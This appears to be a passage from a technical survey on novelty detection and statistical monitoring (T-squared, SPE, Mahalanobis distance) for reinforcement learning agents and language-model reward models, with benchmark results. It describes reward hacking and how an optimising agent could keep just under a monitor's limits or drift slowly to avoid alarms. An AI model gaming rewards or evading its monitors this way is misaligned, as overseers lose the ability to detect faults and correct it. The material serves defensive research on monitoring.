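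*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses a distance to choose between two controllers for a simulated particle accelerator. One is a learned policy that sets the strengths of 22 magnets quickly but may fail in conditions unlike those in its training. The other, extremum seeking, makes small adjustments and follows those that improve a measured score. It needs no model of the accelerator, but it is slow with so many magnets and can settle on a poor solution.

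A variational autoencoder compresses each profile of the particle beam from 16,000 numbers into a code of three. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the code from the average determines which controller acts. Saxena and Scheinker also plot the reconstruction error, the counterpart of SPE, which rises when they move one of the magnets by up to a metre, but they don't use it to choose the controller.

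In their plots, the distance is about 2 to 4 for most normal profiles and about 5 or 6 when the magnet has moved furthest. If these are squared distances, which average 3 for a code of three standard normal numbers, about 11% of normal profiles would exceed 6. A threshold low enough to detect the moved magnet would then often switch controllers during normal operation. Also using the reconstruction error to decide when to switch might better distinguish a moved magnet from normal operation.

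The reference set also differs from the policy's training data. Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on profiles produced by random changes around an expert's magnet settings, while the policy learned from many different starting beams. A profile can therefore resemble the autoencoder's training data but not the policy's, or the reverse.

In *OperAItor*, the two statistics monitor the simulated chemical plant, not the language model that responds to its faults. The monitor keeps 23 of 42 directions, which explain 95.6% of the variance. Its SPE limit is 5.07, close to the theoretical 4.78, but its T-squared limit is 67.9, far above the theoretical 42.1. This is probably because the reference set includes disturbances and periods at reduced throughput, so the scores are far from normally distributed. Using the theoretical T-squared limit for an agent with similarly varied experience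 could therefore cause many false alarms.

In the initial protocol, the monitor confirms a fault after either statistic exceeds its limit for three consecutive samples, taken every half minute. When a pressure sensor became biased 15 minutes into a test run, the monitor confirmed the fault within a minute, mainly because SPE rose. The larger rise in T-squared came at about 47 minutes, after the false readings had affected the plant's controllers. A later protocol begins a decision when a conventional alarm sounds or SPE stays above its limit, so T-squared no longer triggers a decision by itself.

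These statistics do not test whether the language model is in a familiar situation. They can be normal while the model receives an unfamiliar kind of instruction, and a high SPE does not mean that the model's judgement has become unreliable. To check whether the situation is familiar to the model, designers would need a second monitor fitted to the model's own inputs or features.

### How an agent differs from a plant

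A plant's equipment and chemistry largely determine which states it visits, but an agent's states depend on its policy, so a change in the policy changes the data even if the world stays the same. If the delivery robot learns a safe short cut, its states on the new route may raise both statistics although nothing has gone wrong. If the robot avoids every state that causes an alarm, it will never use the short cut, and the designer will never collect the data needed to approve the route.

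Continual learning makes a fixed reference set go out of date. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this with five language-model agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed. The researchers compared the agents' answers at different times, reduced the state of the whole group to a single number, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. They did not use T-squared or SPE, so the chart cannot distinguish an extreme version of normal behaviour from a broken relationship between variables.

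With fixed limits, the chart gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Adaptive limits, based on the latest 200 time points, avoided most of these. The researchers then made one agent give a useless reply to other agents increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart detected the change when the increase was spread over 10 time points. When the increase was spread over 800, the chart largely stayed within its limits while the other agents' answers became less accurate.

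Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently slow change can go undetected by any adaptive chart of this kind. The proof assumes independent samples, which their own simulations do not produce. They also conjecture that no monitor can both permit legitimate learning and detect every slow attack, but this remains unproven. In practice, external checks could make the problem easier. For example, a designer in their experiment could keep testing the agents on the 40 questions with fixed answers, where legitimate learning should not reduce accuracy.

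Optimisation creates a more serious difference. Process faults such as stuck valves happen by accident, whereas an agent that maximises a reward searches for states where the reward is high, including states where the reward is wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieves. In one example, a traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under typical driving, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises speed alone.

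For example, if the vacuum cleaner's reward is the dust collected, the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), towards more dust with no change in cleanliness. Half of the squared length of this direction lies in the residual subspace, so moving three standard deviations along it gives an SPE of 4.5, whereas training states had an SPE of zero. A reward fitted only to the principal score would weight both features equally, so the agent would gain nothing directly from separating them. The agent could still separate them by accident, or because doing so made some other task easier.

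Laidlaw and colleagues reduce reward hacking by penalising a policy during training if it visits different states and actions from the base policy. Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does, subtract 1 and square the result. They then average these squares over the base policy's visits. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, improving the penalised proxy reward guarantees an improvement in the true reward. The penalty must be larger when the proxy and true rewards are more weakly correlated.

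If the features are normally distributed with the same covariance under both policies, the divergence is e^(T²) - 1, where T² is the full T-squared of the new policy's average features relative to the base policy. In the earlier example with a correlation of -0.94, moving one average up and the other down by half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.29. Moving both up by half a standard deviation gives about 4,200. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a policy from breaking a correlation but allows moderate changes that follow it.

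But putting a monitor's limit into the objective gives the agent a reason to stay just below it. With a correlation of 0.99 between the vacuum cleaner's two features, the 1% limit for SPE is 0.066, so the agent could keep the dust 0.36 standard deviations higher than the cleanliness at every step without causing an alarm. In normal operation the difference varies in both directions, so a chart of the average residual would soon detect a constant one. If the designer also penalises the average, the agent can learn to keep that within its limit too. A detector that leaves many directions untested, such as the 50-component version for Atari, would let an optimiser deviate much more without being detected.

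Keeping the limit out of the reward does not fully solve this problem. If designers retrain or discard every policy that causes alarms, they select for policies that avoid alarms, whatever else those policies do. It would be safer to keep one monitor out of training and selection, and to use it only for occasional checks.

### Responding to an alarm

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose one state in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 90% of these with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million steps it detects 90 dangerous states and gives 9,999 false alarms. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if preventing one accident justifies about 111 unnecessary stops.

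At a 1% false alarm rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would have about six false alarms a minute. Reducing this to one a day would require a rate of about one in a million. With two directions and normally distributed data, the T-squared limit would rise from 9.21 to 27.3. Checking such a limit would take many millions of steps of normal operation, and the results in *OperAItor* suggest that theoretical limits can already be far off at 1%.

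Designers can reduce this drawback by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The delivery robot could slow down after one alarm and stop to ask for help only if the alarm persists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking for help or planning cautiously when the reward is uncertain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case reward, or comparing each state's reward with that of a known baseline. In the vacuum cleaner example, if the true reward could be either feature, recycling dust at (2, -1) has a worst-case reward of -1 and ordinary cleaning at (1, 1) has a worst-case reward of 1, so the cautious agent cleans the floor. Planning for the worst case can make the agent too cautious if it considers many implausible rewards.

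Switching to another controller helps only if that controller does not have the same weakness. In the accelerator, extremum seeking uses the same measure of beam quality as the learned policy's reward. This is reasonable when a magnet moves, because the measure remains valid even if the policy is wrong. But if the reward were wrong in the new state, extremum seeking would also optimize the wrong quantity.

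During training, Zhang and colleagues remove the data that the detector flags, and they discard a whole sequence of steps if it flags at least half of them. This protects the agent from corrupted images, as they intended. But if the unfamiliar data came from a real change in the world, removing them would prevent the agent from learning to handle the change. A designer could instead set such data aside for a person to examine.

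A correct alarm can also lead to a harmful action. *OperAItor* tested language models on 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant shutdown without an agent. Under the initial protocol, GPT-5 nano reduced the number of shutdowns to 9. There were 5 when a simulator checked its proposals first, and 11 when a second call to the same model reviewed them instead. Each combination ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

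In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's liquid level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes instead of 46. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions tested could keep the plant within its safe limits, so the appropriate response was to call for help. The simulation paused while the agent made decisions, which took nearly three minutes on average when the simulator checked them. In a working plant, the fault would have kept developing during that time.

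## Test results for novelty detectors on reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers test novelty detectors on these agents much as process engineers test monitors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They fit each detector to normal episodes, introduce a fault at a known step, and check whether the detector's scores rise.

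### One lander and nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a craft softly. The state has eight variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two that show whether each leg is touching the ground. They trained one policy and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They tested the detectors on 20 more episodes for each fault, with the fault starting a third of the way through.

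Five of the nine faults change the recorded observations after the episode ends. They add random noise, set some readings to zero, shift the mean and variance of every variable, shuffle readings over time, or delay them. The other four act while the agent is playing, so they also change which states it reaches. One makes the engine repeat an old command. The remaining three make each movement larger than it should be, at once, gradually, or only when the main engine fires.

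The table gives each detector's mean AUROC over the nine faults.

| Detector | What the score measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | How unusual the averages, spreads and similar summaries of recent readings are | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | How rare the sample was in normal episodes | 0.730 |
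| Ensemble disagreement | How much several predictions of the next state differ | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing the sample after compressing it | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal mean, as in full T-squared | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast the trajectory separates from similar normal ones | 0.539 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations added up over time | 0.495 |

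The averages depend on the choice of faults. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.981 on the sudden shift in mean and variance, and 0.889 on the stuck engine command. Both faults move the craft's recorded state far from normal. It did worse on faults that mainly change how one state follows another. The dynamics ensemble was the best detector for only four of the nine faults.

### Comparing scores at the same step

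A lander is high up at the start of an episode and near the ground at the end, so a detector's score can drift even without a fault. Suppose the score in normal episodes averages 1 at step 100 and 3 at step 300. If a fault starts at step 167 and the score rises from 1 at step 100 to 3 at step 300, it has tripled, but it matches the normal average at both steps.

To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of normal episodes as faulty. A detector that responded only to faults would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these false labels. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.81, and five other detectors, including the dynamics ensemble and the Mahalanobis distance, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

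They therefore used matched-time evaluation. For each faulty episode, they ran a normal one with the same random seed and compared the two episodes' scores at the same step. This lowered the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.90 to 0.54, so almost all of its apparent success came from drift. The dynamics ensemble fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The same reasoning applies to comparing a chemical batch with past batches at the same point in the process.

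A working agent has no fault-free copy to compare itself with. Designers can instead record the mean and standard deviation of the score at each step, then measure how many standard deviations a new score is from the mean for that step. This requires episodes that follow a similar timetable. If a delivery robot works all day on different routes, step 300 doesn't mark a comparable point each day, so its designers would have to match states by something else, such as the stage of the delivery.

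### Six tasks and fifteen detectors

The same group ran a larger test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), comparing fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The tasks were LunarLander, a two-link pendulum, three robots that run or walk, and a miniature version of the video game Breakout. The states had between 6 and 45 variables, except in Breakout, where a fixed random projection turned about 1,600 binary pixels into 128 numbers.

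The researchers chose the severity of each fault before running any detector, so they could not pick levels that favoured their own method. They also excluded combinations of task and fault whose effects they could not control. The main averages cover only the four faults they could control in all six tasks: random noise, readings set to zero, the sudden shift and the stuck command.

Their own method uses two neural networks. One predicts the change in state from the current state and action. The other predicts the reverse change, from the next state back to the current one. The method compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how far the result is from its usual value at that step, and averages the last 20 deviations. The idea came from physics, where researchers compare the probability of a trajectory with that of its time reversal.

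The table compares this method with five others. One of them, DEXTER, comes from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024). DEXTER calculates many summary statistics of each state variable's recent history, such as the number of peaks and the autocorrelation, and gives each variable its own isolation forest. The third column shows the share of normal steps a detector would flag if its limit were low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps.

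| Detector | Average AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Average detection delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| State autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Dynamics ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward and backward prediction | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

Without the backward network, the detector had about the same AUROC (the difference was not statistically significant) and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend using only the forward network.

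Much of the method's lead over the dynamics ensemble, which was 0.041 overall, may come from averaging over time. At the middle severity level, averaging 20 results instead of using one raised the method's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Mittag and colleagues describe this averaging only for their own family of detectors, although it could be added to the ensemble too. Until somebody tests that, the comparison is stronger evidence that accumulating prediction errors helps than that this way of calculating them does.

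The delays are also hard to compare, because the two tests set the alarm limit differently. In the first benchmark, the limit for the dynamics ensemble was the highest score in a set of normal data, and the average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. In the larger test, the limit was the 95th percentile of normal scores, and the delay was 12.5 steps. With that limit, 5% of normal steps raise an alarm, or about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. Even a detector that produced random, independent scores would exceed it within about 20 steps on average. Some of the shortest delays may therefore come from false alarms that happened to occur just after the fault began.

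### Shuffled sensors

The fault closest to joint novelty is the correlation break, which separately shuffles the values of some state variables over the steps after the fault begins. Each variable keeps the same set of values, so its average, spread and range do not change, but the values no longer match those of the other variables at the same step.

The earlier example of two quality variables with a correlation of -0.94 shows what to expect from the two statistics. Shuffling one variable over many lots reduces the correlation to about zero. This increases the variance along the rising diagonal from 0.06 to 1, so SPE exceeds its 1% limit on about 53% of lots and has an AUROC of 0.85. The variance along the falling diagonal decreases from 1.94 to 1, so retained T-squared is lower than usual and has an AUROC of only 0.40. A chart for either variable alone has an AUROC of 0.5.

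Shuffling also destroys the order of the readings in an agent's states. A lander's height normally changes smoothly, but after shuffling it jumps from step to step. This helps explain why a detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 0.999 on this fault in the first benchmark and raised an alarm immediately. In the larger test, which covered five severity levels and ten policies, the same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.940 on LunarLander.

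The following table gives the AUROC for shuffled readings in the five tasks where the fault passed the check. These results are separate from the averages in the previous table.

| Detector | LunarLander | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| State autoencoder | 0.664 | 0.879 | 0.815 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
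| Forward prediction error | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Dynamics ensemble | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.957 | 0.881 |
| Forward and backward prediction | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DEXTER examines each variable on its own, so of the two effects of shuffling, it can detect the lost order but not the broken relationships between variables. The Mahalanobis distance can detect only the broken relationships, because it examines one state at a time. DEXTER did much better on LunarLander, which has only eight variables, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on the other four tasks, which have between 17 and 128. More variables probably mean more relationships to break. This is good evidence that checking variables jointly helps an agent with many correlated readings, as it does in a plant.

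Prediction-based detectors can use both effects, and they did best overall. The cumulative sum did worse than chance in all five tasks, with an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.48. Normal readings often stay on one side of their mean for many steps, which makes the sum grow. Shuffling mixes high and low readings, so more deviations cancel out.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER for a different problem, so its results here do not contradict their claims. They point out that a smudge on a robot's camera causes similar errors at every step, whereas most earlier tests added noise that was independent from one step to the next. In some of their tests, the noise starts out independent and becomes autocorrelated. They argue that prediction errors are unlikely to reveal such a change if it barely affects how one state leads to the next. They report that DEXTER outperformed the dynamics ensemble on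 these tests, but neither of the two later benchmarks includes this kind of noise.

### Why delayed observations look normal

The delay fault replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation is a state that the agent was in, so nothing about it is unusual. On LunarLander, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.504 and the autoencoder had 0.507.

Looking at several states in a row hardly helps either, because the delayed states still follow one another normally. On LunarLander, a version of the forward and backward method that ignores actions had an AUROC of 0.517. Including the recorded actions helps because they are not delayed, so the craft seems to respond to its engines a few steps late. The full method, which includes the actions, had an AUROC of about 0.68, and the dynamics ensemble had 0.733. Actions mattered less in Breakout, where the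 method had 0.662 without them and 0.680 with them. The best result in Breakout was 0.720, for a version of DEXTER that accumulates its scores over time.

These were the only two tasks in which the delay fault passed the check. The researchers also added the delay after each episode ended, so the policy never acted on old information. An agent with a real delay would steer by its past position and might overshoot, which would make the fault more dangerous but might also make it easier to detect.

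### Prediction errors compared with SPE

Like SPE, a prediction error is a residual from a learned relationship. It is the part of the next state that the current state and action do not explain. The dynamics ensemble samples several predictions, and its score is the squared length of the error for the closest one. The forward-only method scales the error by its normal covariance. Before the adjustment for each step, its score is therefore half the T-squared of the prediction errors, plus a constant.

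*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses the same principle with a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe. The detector flags novelty when the observations differ too much from the predictions, and an operator then decides how to retrain the agent.

The main difference from SPE is that the relationship connects two moments in time. A closer counterpart would be dynamic principal component analysis on samples of the state, action and next state. Neither benchmark tested this, so their results support monitoring residuals over time but do not measure how well SPE would do.

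Prediction errors can also be small in an entirely new situation. If the delivery robot drives fast through a crowd, its position may change exactly as its speed implies. To cover such cases, Mittag and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action together. The distance alone had an average AUROC of 0.862, and adding it to their method did not improve detection. But all four faults in the averages also disturb the transitions, so these tests were unlikely to show any benefit from adding it.

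Neither benchmark tested T-squared on the retained components together with SPE. The Mahalanobis distance combines all directions into one score, and the autoencoder's score leaves out how far its code is from normal. The Atari detector described earlier measures distance within its 50 components but leaves out the error outside them. All the tasks are small simulations with faults that the researchers designed, and Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out real sensor noise, worn hardware and combinations of faults.

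### Whether an alarm marks a wrong reward

These benchmarks test whether a detector responds to a change, not whether the reward is wrong after the change. None of the fifteen detectors in the larger test uses the reward as an input, so their scores stayed the same when the researchers changed only the recorded reward. A cumulative sum that included the reward detected the larger changes with an AUROC of up to 0.96. Faults added after an episode cannot affect what the agent did or achieved during it, so a detector can score well on these faults without indicating when to distrust a reward.

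The closest evidence comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that compresses each response into a code meant to keep only information about people's preferences. They calculated the Mahalanobis distance of each code from the codes of responses written before this training, and flagged a response if a distance that large had a probability below 1% under a chi-square distribution. They used GPT-4 to judge which responses had exploited the reward model. They report that, across four language models and 15 data sets, these responses were consistently far from the earlier ones, while normal responses stayed close.

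This is encouraging for T-squared, but GPT-4's judgement is only a substitute for the true reward, and it may miss the same faults as the reward model. Miao and colleagues did not also measure reconstruction error, so a response could be unusual in ways that its code does not capture. They also suggest penalising large distances during training, but as with the monitors discussed earlier, this would make the distance a weaker check afterwards.

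*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares language models trained with different penalties for moving away from their starting behaviour. Stronger penalties produced responses closer to the average of the reward model's training data, but a group of reward models disagreed more about their scores. Familiar responses therefore did not always have reliable rewards. However, the study measured the angle between a response's features and the average, ignoring the covariance between features, so it could have missed unusual combinations. Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect measure of error, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

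*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains one network to imitate the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor on inputs unlike those in training, so the method uses the size of the error to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses when choosing the best of several. The paper reports that this can reduce exploitation of the reward model, though it notes that researchers disagree about how well such errors detect novelty.

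Researchers can directly measure whether novelty predicts a wrong reward only in a task where they can calculate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides such a task, using written explanations that a program can score exactly. It measures the gap between the true reward and several imperfect substitutes, and how often each substitute gives the worse of two explanations a higher score. One substitute did so in 20.8% of pairs because it could not detect padding, so it scored explanations that cited everything higher than precise ones.

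The study does not test novelty detectors, but researchers could add them. They could fit T-squared and SPE to explanations whose rewards they had checked, calculate both statistics for new explanations, and use AUROC to measure how well they distinguish large reward errors from small ones. No published study appears to have done this with these two statistics. The choice of features would matter as much as the choice of statistics. A monitor that included the number of citations could flag an explanation that cited everything, but one that used only the faulty substitute's inputs might miss the padding.
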